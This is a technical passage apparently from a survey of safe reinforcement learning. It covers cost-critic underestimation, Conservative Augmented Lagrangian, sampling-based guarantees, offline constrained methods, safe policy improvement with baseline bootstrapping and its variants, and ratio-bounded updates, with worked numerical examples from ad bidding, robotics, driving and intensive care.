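Converting a per-episode cost limit into a limit for the critic's discounted estimate assumes that the cost is spread evenly over the episode. With 400 steps, γ = 0.975 and a limit of 10 per episode, the critic's limit is about 1. Comparing the critic's output with 10 would allow roughly ten times too much cost.

### Why errors in cost do more damage

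A reward critic can be useful even when its estimates are far from the true values, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Adding 5 to all its estimates changes no decision. A cost critic's estimates must also be close to the true values, because the Lagrange multiplier update compares them with the cost limit d. If every cost estimate is 2 too low and d is 26, a policy with a true cost of 27 has an estimated cost of 25. The multiplier then falls when it should rise, and the next policy update shifts the policy toward higher-cost actions.

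Wu and colleagues point out that this is abrupt, since for a given policy the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the estimated cost is below the limit and infinite if it is above. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same argument to justify being cautious about cost in its offline method. Reward errors still do harm when they change the ranking, as with the $3 bid that looked better than it was.

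Cost estimates also tend to err in the dangerous direction. When λ is above zero, the policy favors actions with low estimated cost. Suppose two actions each truly cost 10, and each estimate is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 12 only if both are too high, so on average it is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9. With ten such actions it is close to 8. In general, if the errors average zero,

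$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \hat Q_c(s,a)\big] \le \min_a Q_c(s,a)$$

This is the overestimation of reward with the sign reversed, and it spreads to earlier states in the same way. If each step lowers the estimate by 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total error can approach 10.

Distribution shift should make this worse by increasing the critic's errors. Wu and colleagues checked this on SAC-Lag, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. They ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted cost, and compared it with the critic's estimate. The critic's estimates were far too low, and the policy often broke the cost limit.

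On-policy data doesn't remove the bias. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, made the same comparison over 1,000 episodes for two on-policy methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, and found consistent underestimation in both. Their method stores unsafe states the policy has recently visited and adds a cost to similar states. To keep the added cost from growing too large, they estimate the critic's current bias from episodes the current policy has just run. A semi-batch learner can store unsafe states from its last batch, but it can't estimate the bias this way during `train(D)`, because the target policy hasn't run any episodes yet.

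### Conservative Augmented Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues designed Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) to counter the underestimation of cost in off-policy training. It replaces SAC-Lag's cost estimate with a conservative upper bound and adds a penalty to damp the oscillation.

The bound comes from E cost critics with the same architecture and the same training data but different random starting weights. Where there are many records, their estimates should come together. Where there are few, the estimates tend to differ. If Q̄_c is the mean of the estimates and σ their standard deviation, the bound is

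$$U(s,a) = \bar Q_c(s,a) + k\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Suppose four critics estimate a policy's cost at 22, 24, 25 and 29, and the limit d is 26. This example uses one number per critic for simplicity, whereas CAL computes the bound for each state and action and averages it over a mini-batch. The mean is 25, so the policy passes on the mean. The standard deviation is about 2.55, so at k = 0.5 the bound is about 26.3 and the policy fails. With the same spread, the policy would need a mean of at most about 24.7 to pass at k = 0.5 and 20.9 at k = 2.

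The penalty comes from the *augmented Lagrangian* method in optimisation theory. With U now standing for the average bound, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(U-d) - \frac{c}{2}\,(U-d)^2$$

as long as λ/c is greater than d − U. Otherwise the policy is comfortably below the limit and simply maximises its estimated return. The c in this formula is a constant that sets the weight of the squared term, and has nothing to do with the cost function c(s, a). In the gradient that updates the policy, the effect is to replace λ with a corrected multiplier:

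$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - c\,(d-U)\big)$$

With λ = 1 and c = 10, the penalty weight in the example is 1 + 10 × 0.275, or about 3.7. This correction takes effect immediately, whereas a single ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.0003 would raise λ from 1 to 1.00008. The weight drops just as quickly when U falls. It is 0.5 at U = 25.95 and zero at 25.9 or below, so once the policy is back under the limit, training can return to increasing reward before λ falls.

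Wu and colleagues give two proofs about the penalty. The first shows that adding it does not change the solutions. They rewrite the limit as an equation, U − d + u = 0, where u ≥ 0 is how far the cost is below the limit. A squared penalty on the left-hand side is zero wherever the equation holds, and therefore at every solution. The best u is max(0, d − U − λ/c), and substituting it gives the two cases above. The proof assumes that if the limit binds at the best policy, the Lagrange multiplier there is positive.

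The second proof adapts a 1987 argument by Platt and Barr. It defines an "energy", ‖π̇‖² + ½λ̇², from the speeds at which the policy π and the multiplier λ change. If c is large enough, this energy falls steadily near a local optimum, so the updates shrink instead of switching back and forth like the two bidding policies. Both proofs treat U as a given function of the policy and concern the *estimated* limit, so a policy that settles exactly there can still have a true cost above d.

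CAL relies on new data to bring the estimate closer to the truth. As a policy stays near a local optimum and collects data there, the critics' estimates move closer together, so the margin kσ shrinks. The policy may then move closer to the true limit.

### Benchmarks and ablations

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on two groups of simulated robot tasks, with six random seeds per task. In Safety-Gym, a robot has to reach a button or push a box to a goal, and it incurs a cost for hitting obstacles or pressing the wrong button. In the velocity-limited MuJoCo tasks, the cost is the robot's speed, and the limit is half the speed that an unconstrained agent reaches after training on a million samples.

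When data was scarce, CAL did better than three off-policy methods: SAC-PIDLag, which adjusts λ with a feedback controller; WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst outcomes; and CVPO, which weakens the link between the policy update and the λ update. CAL also reached rewards similar to those of five on-policy methods (PDO, RCPO, IPO, CRPO and CUP), with fewer violations during training and far fewer samples than the 5 million each of them used. IPO earned higher rewards than CAL on several Safety-Gym tasks but did clearly worse on MuJoCo, and none of the five kept to the cost limit on every task.

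The set-up favored CAL because it made 20 training updates per environment step on most tasks, while most baselines kept their lower default settings. In extra runs on two tasks, the team tested the off-policy methods with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step. More updates improved the baselines' rewards but not their safety.

The team also varied CAL's three main settings one at a time:

| Setting | When it is zero or small | When it is large | Values in the main tests |
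|---|---|---|---|
| k, the weight on the critics' spread | At 0, many more violations; on two tasks the policy never settles under the limit | Lower cost, but eventually lower reward | 0.5, except 0.8 on one task |
| c, the weight of the squared penalty | At 0, severe oscillation that hurts both reward and safety | Steadier training, but slower gains in reward | 10, except 100 or 1,000 on three MuJoCo tasks |
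| E, the number of cost critics | Somewhat higher cost | Somewhat lower cost, mainly on the hardest task, and more computation | 4 on MuJoCo, 6 on Safety-Gym |

The penalty seems to contribute as much to safety as the bound does. CAL, which uses both, had fewer violations than a version with only the bound and a much larger k. But the best c varies by a factor of 100 between tasks. Trying several values is easy in a simulator, but each one might take a deployment on a live platform.

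Early in training on PointButton2, a Safety-Gym task, U was not an upper bound on the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sparse costs, because the critics take longer to learn about collisions when collisions are rare.

### A test by another team

Li and colleagues used CAL as a baseline for their own off-policy method, COX-Q, in which each critic predicts a distribution of outcomes instead of an average. They cut CAL's updates per step from 20 to 1 because, with costs of 0 or 1, 20 updates quickly made the policy too cautious to earn much reward. Wu and colleagues had used 20 on the sparse costs of Safety-Gym without reporting this problem, so sparsity alone may not explain the excess caution.

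The hardest comparison was simulated driving in traffic. Each method trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. In the table, a test episode is unsafe if the car collided, left the road or seriously broke a traffic rule. The training figures cover collisions and leaving the road.

| Scenario | Unsafe test episodes: SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q | Unsafe events in training: SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
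|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 196 | 193 | 103 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 53 | 24 | 14 | 1,755 | 739 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 81 | 36 | 21 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 1,794 |

COX-Q was safer in the test, but CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training among the five methods in the study. On a platform that collects its data by serving customers, safety during training matters as much as safety in the final test.

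All the methods exceeded the formal limit. An unsafe event cost 10 and the limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows 2 unsafe episodes in 2,000. The best method had 14. Li and colleagues deliberately set the limit close to zero to push the cost as low as possible. They blame the poor overtaking results partly on the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly. Each method was trained only once, so the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

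In their robot navigation tasks, the critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the policies exceeded the limit during both training and testing. The team concludes that when costs are sparse, this bias is a bigger obstacle than the way the policy explores. That is a problem for the first few deployments of a new service, especially if the harm is a rare accident.

When leaving the road had a lower cost than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid the collision. Giving both the same cost worked better.

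### From continuous updates to rounds

Wu and colleagues suggest that CAL may be particularly useful for semi-batch learning because it approaches the best policy from the safe side of the cost limit. This is plausible, since each deployment adds records of the actions the policy takes, so the next policy can use a narrower margin.

In the benchmarks, the policy kept changing as it acted, so training could correct the critics' cost estimates soon after a collision. During `train(D)`, however, the critics learn about cost only from data collected by earlier policies.

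The critics can also all err in the same direction. They share their data and architecture, so more training on the same records may bring their estimates closer to one another without bringing them closer to the truth. Suppose a policy that bids $3 has a true cost of 40, but the critics estimate it at 20, 20.5, 20.5 and 21. At k = 0.5 the bound is 20.7, and even at k = 10 it is only 24, still under a limit of 26. Raising k doesn't help much when the critics share an error, because k only multiplies the differences between them. Li and colleagues see a related weakness in COX-Q, whose critics may be too similar on unfamiliar data.

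Setting k = 0.5 is not very cautious either. Even if the uncertainty about the true cost were exactly a normal distribution with the critics' mean and spread, the bound would be at least as high as the true cost only 69% of the time, compared with 98% at k = 2. Wu and colleagues call U an approximate upper bound "with high confidence" in reference to runs with k = 2, but they used k = 0.5 on almost every benchmark task.

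The benchmark results on updates per step don't carry over directly either. Making 20 updates per step with mini-batches of 256 uses each record about 5,000 times, while one pass over a week of platform data uses it once.

Between deployments, CAL must train fully offline, a setting that Wu and colleagues leave to future work. They tested CAL in rounds only once, in a four-week trial on an advertising platform.

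### What a guarantee requires

An ensemble bound like CAL's is a heuristic, but *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for its method. The method updates its policy only between episodes, so it is a semi-batch loop with very small batches.

The SBSRL method models the environment with a Gaussian process, which describes a range of functions that fit the data. It draws M possible versions of the environment from this model and accepts a policy only if its expected cost in every version stays below a limit slightly stricter than the actual one. With the four estimates above, such a rule would compare the highest, 29, with the limit. Under the theorem's assumptions, the policy meets the limit on expected cost in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

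These assumptions are demanding. The true environment must lie within a known distance of a prior model, random disturbances must follow a normal distribution, and at least one policy must be safe in every environment that the prior model allows. M must also be large enough that at least one sample probably comes close to the truth:

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)}$$

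Here d_x is the number of state variables, B bounds the error of the prior model, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With the illustrative values δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 2, a system with four state variables needs about 66,000 samples, and one with eight needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large but report that far fewer samples work in practice.

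In simulation, SBSRL stayed under the cost limit throughout on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five seeds each. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. SBSRL was then used with an ensemble of neural networks to train a real remote-controlled race car, starting from recorded drives. Over three seeds, the ensemble version stayed safe, and a version that used only the mean had higher costs. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so the car results are evidence that this sort of caution helps, which also supports CAL's approach, but not evidence for the guarantee.

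### Learning from stored records alone

Researchers in offline safe reinforcement learning study the problem that `train(D)` has to solve. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives a common formulation, which adds a limit on how far the policy π may move from the behaviour policy π_β:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad \mathrm{Div}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

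Div measures the difference between the two policies. Limiting it excludes the policy that bids $3, even if all the critics estimate that its cost is low, but also makes each round's improvement smaller. CAL has no such limit, and only the differences between its critics discourage it from moving away from the data.

Other offline methods raise the cost estimate itself. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the same bound as CAL, the mean plus k standard deviations, even though fewer policies will then pass. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead raises the estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a set value. This requires identifying which actions are unfamiliar, but it doesn't rely on differences between critics.

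A simpler precaution is to train for a stricter limit than the real one, say 24 instead of 26. According to *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this can produce a nearly optimal policy that fully satisfies the real limit, with the same order of magnitude of data. A fixed margin also protects against errors the critics share, if those errors are smaller than the margin. But the paper's result requires data that covers the situations and actions the new policy will produce.

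Coverage is a particular problem for the price update, as Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, explain. Every update of λ uses the estimated cost of the current policy, including all the intermediate versions that never act. If the data doesn't cover those versions, their estimates are unreliable and can move the price the wrong way. Ko and colleagues measure coverage with the ratio

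$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}$$

where μ^π is how often the policy would produce a given state and action (with later steps discounted), and μ_D is how often they occur in the data. If a policy would make a certain $3 bid in 10% of its steps and the data contains that bid in 0.1% of its records, the ratio is at least 100. If the data contains none, it is infinite.

The PDOCRL algorithm reweights the stored records instead of evaluating each intermediate policy, so the data only has to cover one optimal policy. Data from a platform that has never bid more than $1.20 doesn't meet this condition if the best policy sometimes bids $1.50. Under some further assumptions, PDOCRL finds a policy that is nearly optimal and nearly within the cost limit, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement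 Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) had already achieved this rate for linear models.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that offline Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate, diverge, or become so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Its method avoids much of this trouble by choosing λ, the weight on cost, from a few fixed values instead of adjusting it finely. A bandit algorithm learns from results which value to pick. The method then gives each record the reward r − λ(c − (1−γ)d), and an existing offline algorithm trains on the records for a few updates. On a standard set of offline safety tasks, two values of λ were enough to match or beat earlier methods, and using more than five added little.

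For the general version of their method, Chemingui and colleagues prove that the distance from the ideal solution is at most the offline algorithm's error plus a term that shrinks to zero as the price updates continue. More computation reduces only the second term. The proof applies to an average over all the policies from training, like the 60/40 mixture of bold and cautious bidding, so it does not cover deploying only the last policy.

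Any training method's own estimate of its policy's cost is weak evidence that the policy is safe to deploy. Searching for a policy with a cost bound below 26 favors policies whose costs are underestimated, so a bound of 25.9 is partly a result of the search. The same effect made the lower of two noisy estimates average 9 when both actions cost 10.

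## Updating a policy without falling below the one in use

A platform that replaces its bidding policy every Monday already has one that works reasonably well. *Safe policy improvement* uses that policy's records to train a new one that, with high probability, performs at most a small permitted shortfall ζ worse than the old one. In most methods, the new policy does what the old one did where there are few records of an action.

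### How a lucky record misleads training

Suppose the platform sorts its evening auctions into 100 situations, and each comes up 1,000 times in a batch. In each situation the current policy makes a normal bid 998 times and a high bid twice. A normal bid earns $1.00 on average. A high bid earns $4 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages $0.80 and is the worse choice.

Two tries are too few to find this out. At least one of the two high bids pays off 36% of the time, and then the recorded average for high bids is $2 or $4. A learner that picks the action with the best recorded average will therefore switch to high bids in about 36 of the 100 situations. Based on the recorded averages, the new policy should earn $1.44 per auction, but in use it earns about $0.93, less than the policy it replaced.

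Trying more high bids would reduce the chance of wrongly preferring them, but slowly. That chance is still about 19% after 50 high bids in a situation, and it falls to about 0.3% after 500. The current policy needs 250,000 auctions in that situation to make 500 high bids.

The problem here is too few records, whereas the $3 bid in the earlier example looked good because there were none. Laroche and colleagues had this problem even with large datasets, because their baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them.

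### Baseline bootstrapping, step by step

Their remedy, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), needs the baseline's action probabilities, the records, and a threshold N_∧ that the engineer chooses.

1. Count how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data.
2. Mark every pair with a count below N_∧ as uncertain.
3. Build a model of the environment from the records, using the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state.
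4. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability it has under the baseline. Give all the remaining probability to the trusted action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

With a threshold of 500, SPIBB would leave the bidding policy in the example unchanged, with high bids at 0.2% and normal bids at 99.8%. The platform would gain nothing in those situations, but it would avoid the loss.

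Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions. The table adds invented visit counts and a threshold of 250, which make actions 1 and 4 uncertain, as in their example.

| Action | Estimated value | Visits | Baseline | SPIBB | Capped variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 400 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

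Action 4 looks best, but SPIBB cannot raise its probability based on only 200 visits. It also cannot lower the probability of action 1, which looks worst. The capped variant (Π_≤b-SPIBB in the paper) treats the baseline's probability as a maximum for uncertain actions, so it can drop action 1. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this variant, but in most of their experiments it was safer than the original and achieved higher returns.

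### The theorem in numbers

For the original version they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi_{new}) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big)$$

V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Ĵ is a policy's return in the model from step 3, so the last bracket is the improvement estimated from the data. The first term allows for errors in the model. It shrinks with the square root of N_∧, so halving it takes four times as many visits. The factor 2^|S| appears because the model has to be right about where each action leads, and it makes the logarithm grow in proportion to the number of states.

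Take the small grid from the first experiment, with 25 squares, four moves, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.05 and N_∧ = 20, a value Laroche and colleagues tested, the first term is

$$\frac{4}{0.05}\sqrt{0.1 \times 25.6} \approx 128$$

The theorem then guarantees that a return between 0 and 1 will fall by no more than about 128. If the estimated improvement is 0.1, the threshold must be about 33 million visits to rule out any loss. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a tighter proof could halve the first term, but the threshold would still be about 8 million visits.

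An earlier bound by Petrik and co-authors depended on the visit count of the least-visited state-action pair in the dataset, which made it too loose to guarantee anything in all of these experiments. SPIBB's bound uses a visit-count threshold, N_∧, that the engineer chooses, so one rarely tried action no longer ruins the guarantee for every other action. The engineer can raise N_∧ until the bound is informative, provided enough pairs still meet the threshold for the policy to improve.

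The proof also assumes that the set of states is finite and that the baseline itself gathered the data. A semi-batch learner meets the second assumption if it trains only on its latest batch, but not if it pools its batches.

### Tests on grids and random environments

In the grid experiment, a program has to get from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, left 10%, right 10%, and backwards 5%. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 10 to 10,000 runs through the grid, and trained each method on every dataset. They reported the average return over all trained policies and the average over the worst 1%, which is more useful to someone who gets only one dataset a week.

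Plain training on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of results fell below the baseline, at times even with very large datasets. SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline, except that the original version fell slightly short with a low threshold and only 10 runs of data.

Other cautious methods did worse or needed precise tuning. Robust MDP, which optimizes for the worst environment compatible with the data, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data was plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, worked well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like plain training, and at 0.004 it was too cautious to approach the goal. Finding the right weight on a live platform would require deploying a few bad policies first.

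In a second experiment, on randomly generated environments with 50 states, the benefit of SPIBB depended on how good the baseline was. With a baseline near the optimum, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs, counting a moderate shortfall as safe. With a baseline only slightly better than random, plain training and RaMDP were both safer and better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious until it had more data because it kept copying a baseline that was easy to beat.

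The team also tried data from a random policy instead of the baseline. SPIBB still did much better than the alternatives, but it was no longer fully safe with 20 or fewer runs and a threshold of 10 or less. This is mild evidence that pooled batches are usable in practice, though the theorem doesn't cover them.

### An error budget in place of a threshold

At a threshold of 250, SPIBB treats 249 visits and no visits alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this rule with a budget. Each action has an error term e(s, a), which shrinks with the square root of its count, and in every state the new policy must satisfy

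$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

Moving probability between well-tested actions is cheap, and moving it to or from a rarely tried one is expensive.

In the four-action table, with the grid's size and δ = 0.05, one version of their error formula gives about 0.41, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.29 for actions 1 to 4. Suppose the error budget is 0.1. Their faster algorithm first takes probability from the worst action and gives it to the one with the most gain per unit of error. Moving all of action 1's probability to action 4 uses 0.1 × (0.41 + 0.29) = 0.07 of the budget. The remaining 0.03 allows a move of about 0.06 from action 2 to action 4. Action 4 rises from 0.20 to about 0.36, an increase SPIBB would have forbidden. Action 3 stays at 0.30, whereas SPIBB would have raised it to 0.70.

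Nadjahi and colleagues prove two results for this method, Soft-SPIBB. The first limits the loss to εV_max/(1 − γ), where ε is the budget, but applies only to policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state when the baseline takes all the later actions. That excludes plans in which several changes help only when made together. On the grid, a budget of 0.1 gives a limit of 2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 requires a budget of 0.005. The budgets that worked well in their random environments were between 0.5 and 2.

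The second result allows longer plans but assumes that uncertainty grows little from one step to the next. On average, the error at the next step may be at most κ times the present error, with κ below 1/γ, or about 1.05 when γ = 0.95. Suppose an action with 10,000 visits leads equally often to four states, no other action leads to those states, and the baseline chooses equally among four actions in each. Each of these next actions then has about 625 visits and four times the error of the first action, so the assumption fails, as it does wherever paths branch faster than they merge.

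The budget resembles the limits in TRPO and PPO, two widely used online algorithms that keep each update close to the previous policy, but those limits are equally strict for well-tested and untested actions. Nadjahi and colleagues explain why such limits don't work on a fixed dataset. If training keeps every update close to the original baseline, the policy can hardly change. If it keeps each update close only to the one before, many small steps eventually lead to the same policy as plain training. Small updates inside `train(D)` therefore don't protect the policy unless something also limits its total distance from the policy that gathered the data.

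### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

SPIBB needs to know the probabilities it copies from the policy in use. A platform can look these up in its own software, but a hospital doesn't know the exact probability that its doctors will choose each treatment. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the probabilities from the data. For example, if doctors gave a drug in 30 of 100 similar cases, the estimate is 0.3.

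The price is an additional shortfall in the guarantee,

$$\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of recorded episodes, R_max the largest reward, and 2δ′ an additional chance that the guarantee fails. No setting of the algorithm reduces this term. If one did, an engineer could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of matching that policy. For the grid, bringing the term down to 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes.

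Simão and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated helicopter that has to leave its area near a target corner without flying too fast. Positions and speeds are continuous, so exact counts are useless, and the program instead counts similar records, giving less weight to less similar ones. For each method and dataset size, they drew 1,000 datasets from a baseline with an average return of 2.27. In the table, the estimated baseline comes from a neural network trained on the recorded actions. Double-DQN is a standard off-policy algorithm without safeguards.

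| Method | Baseline | Better than baseline, 3,000 records | Mean return | Better than baseline, 10,000 records | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-DQN | not used | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |
| RaMDP | not used | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| SPIBB | known | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB | estimated | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB | known | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100.0% | 3.54 |
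| Soft-SPIBB | estimated | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |

With 10,000 records, RaMDP had a higher average return than SPIBB with an estimated baseline. But the worst 1% of RaMDP's policies returned 0.23 or less, compared with 2.15 or less for SPIBB. Knowing the baseline matters most when data are scarce. With 3,000 records, SPIBB with an estimated baseline produced an improvement not much more than half the time.

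The SPIBB thresholds in these runs were 3 and 1, far below the millions in the theorem, and they applied to a count that includes partly similar records. The case for deploying such a policy rests on experiments like this one, because the theorem adds little at these sample sizes.

On the same task, Laroche and colleagues trained an unprotected DQN repeatedly on one set of 10,000 records, changing only the random seed, and got very different policies. SPIBB's results were stable at thresholds of 4 and above. So some of the risk in a weekly release comes from the training run itself, even with good data.

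### Changing a few decisions and deferring the rest

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents Decision Points RL (DPRL), which does not need to know or copy the baseline's probabilities. DPRL considers an action in a state only if the data contain it at least N_∧ times and its average recorded return is at least as high as the average for that state. States with such an action are *decision points*, where DPRL recommends one action. In all other states it outputs "defer", and the previous decision-maker chooses the action.

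These averages cover everything that happened after the action, which helps when a common action leads to many rare situations. For example, doctors may have given a treatment 500 times with mostly good outcomes, but each patient's illness took a slightly different course afterwards. A method that penalises unfamiliar states would avoid the treatment because each of those courses is rare. DPRL can recommend it because it averages over all 500 outcomes.

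For a finite number of states, Sharma and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\pi_{DP}) - J(\pi_b) \ge -\frac{V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{C(N_\wedge)}{\delta}}$$

Here C(N_∧) is the number of pairs that reach the threshold. The formula excludes states that the baseline rarely visits, however many there are. Even if all 100 pairs in the small grid reach the threshold, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires about 300,000 visits per pair. That is about a hundredth of the number required to bring SPIBB's first term to the same size, but still far more than most datasets contain.

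Sharma and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a "careless" expert, who acts perfectly except in a few states, where he picks the worst move 90% of the time. DPRL had safer worst cases than the alternatives and a similar average return. SPIBB's worst cases deteriorated when it had to estimate the expert's probabilities, consistent with the helicopter results for small datasets.

In a test on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, with a threshold of 50 similar cases, DPRL deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. Of the four methods compared, only DPRL had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. That estimate comes from old records, not from treating patients. One practical advantage of proposing so few changes is that a physician can read them all before the policy goes into use.

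### Limiting the ratio between two policies

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate approach the problem from the side of harm. *SPoRt* (2025) starts from a base policy with a measured rate of safety violations and limits how much more often a modified policy can violate the same rule. The argument is short. The probability of any particular course of events is a product, with one factor at each step for the action and one for what the environment does next. Suppose the new policy never makes an action more than α times as likely as the base policy does. Over an episode of T steps, no course of events can then become more than α^T times as likely. Adding up all the courses that break the rule gives

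$$\epsilon_{task} \le \epsilon_{base}\,\alpha^T$$

where ε_base and ε_task are the violation probabilities of the base policy and the new one. Nobody has to know how the environment works or which actions are dangerous. The environment and the starting conditions must stay the same, however, and the limit on the ratio must hold in every state, including those that no record covers.

The bound's weakness is that its exponent grows with the number of steps. If a bidding policy acts 24 times a day and the owner lets the bound double, α can be at most about 1.03. With 400 steps, it can be at most 1.0017.

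In Cloete and colleagues' experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. To keep T small, they had the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual, which limited episodes to 21 steps. They estimated from around 10,000 episodes that the base policy's violation probability was at most 0.009. At α = 1.12, the bound for the new policy is about 0.1, and the robot finished 2.1% sooner. At about α = 1.25, the bound reaches 1 and so gives no safety guarantee.

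The policies stayed much safer than the bound guaranteed. As the bound rose to 1, test runs of 1,000 episodes kept giving an upper limit of about 0.025 on the violation probability. This is higher than 0.009 at least partly because 1,000 episodes support only a looser limit. At α = 100, a policy trained without regard to the hazard and only afterwards pulled back within the ratio now steered through the hazard on average, while one trained within the ratio from the start still had a limit of 0.025.

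This bound is better suited to the semi-batch loop than to a single update. Each round produces many episodes from the policy that has just run, so the platform can measure ε_base again every week. It then needs to apply the factor α^T only once, for the next update, no matter how far the policy has moved from the first one.

### What happens when the update repeats

In a semi-batch loop, each new policy becomes the baseline for the next update. The experiments with SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB and DPRL each train one policy from one dataset, and Simão and colleagues leave sequential updates to future work. Some consequences of repeated updates still follow from the rules alone, and the four-action table is enough to show them.

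Suppose the platform trains only on the latest batch, as SPIBB's theorem requires, and the state comes up 1,000 times in every round. The first update gives actions 1 to 4 the probabilities 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2. In every later batch, action 4 occurs about 200 times, below the threshold of 250, so SPIBB copies its probability again. The policy stays the same even if action 4 is the best of the four and the platform tries it 200 times a week for years. Action 2 is no longer tried because its probability is zero, so it counts as uncertain from then on and SPIBB keeps its probability at zero.

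When the batches are pooled, action 4 has 400 visits after the second batch. If its value still looks best, it receives 0.9 and action 1 keeps 0.1. After the third batch, action 1 has 300 visits, which is enough for SPIBB to use its estimated value. That value is low, so the policy settles on action 4. Copying therefore keeps the policy trying rare actions until there is enough evidence to judge them. But the pooled data no longer come from the current baseline alone, so the theorem doesn't apply. Fitting an estimated baseline to the pooled records doesn't restore the guarantee the platform wants, because the estimate is an average of past policies, and the latest one may be better than that average.

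Pooling doesn't help with an action that the first baseline never took. If a bid of $1.50 has probability zero on the first Monday, its count is zero. SPIBB then copies that zero probability into each new policy, so the platform never makes the bid, even if it would earn twice as much. Soft-SPIBB also rules it out, because an action with no visits has an infinite error.

The variants that remove doubtful actions sooner also lose variety in their data sooner. The capped version of SPIBB gives action 1 no probability after the first update, so if that action's estimate was low by chance, no later data will correct it. Laroche and colleagues suggest that the capped version may lose its advantage when learning over several batches, since it may be better to keep exploring the uncertain state-action pairs. DPRL picks a single action at each decision point, so the next batch will contain only that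 action there. In states where DPRL defers to doctors, they continue to make varied choices, so the data there stay richer.

SPoRt loses variety in a way that is easy to calculate. Its policies draw each action from a normal distribution, and the limit on the ratio can hold only if the new distribution is narrower than the old one. With a single action such as a bid, the condition is

$$\frac{\sigma_{base}}{\sigma_{new}}\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{new}-\mu_{base})^2}{2(\sigma_{base}^2-\sigma_{new}^2)}\right) \le \alpha$$

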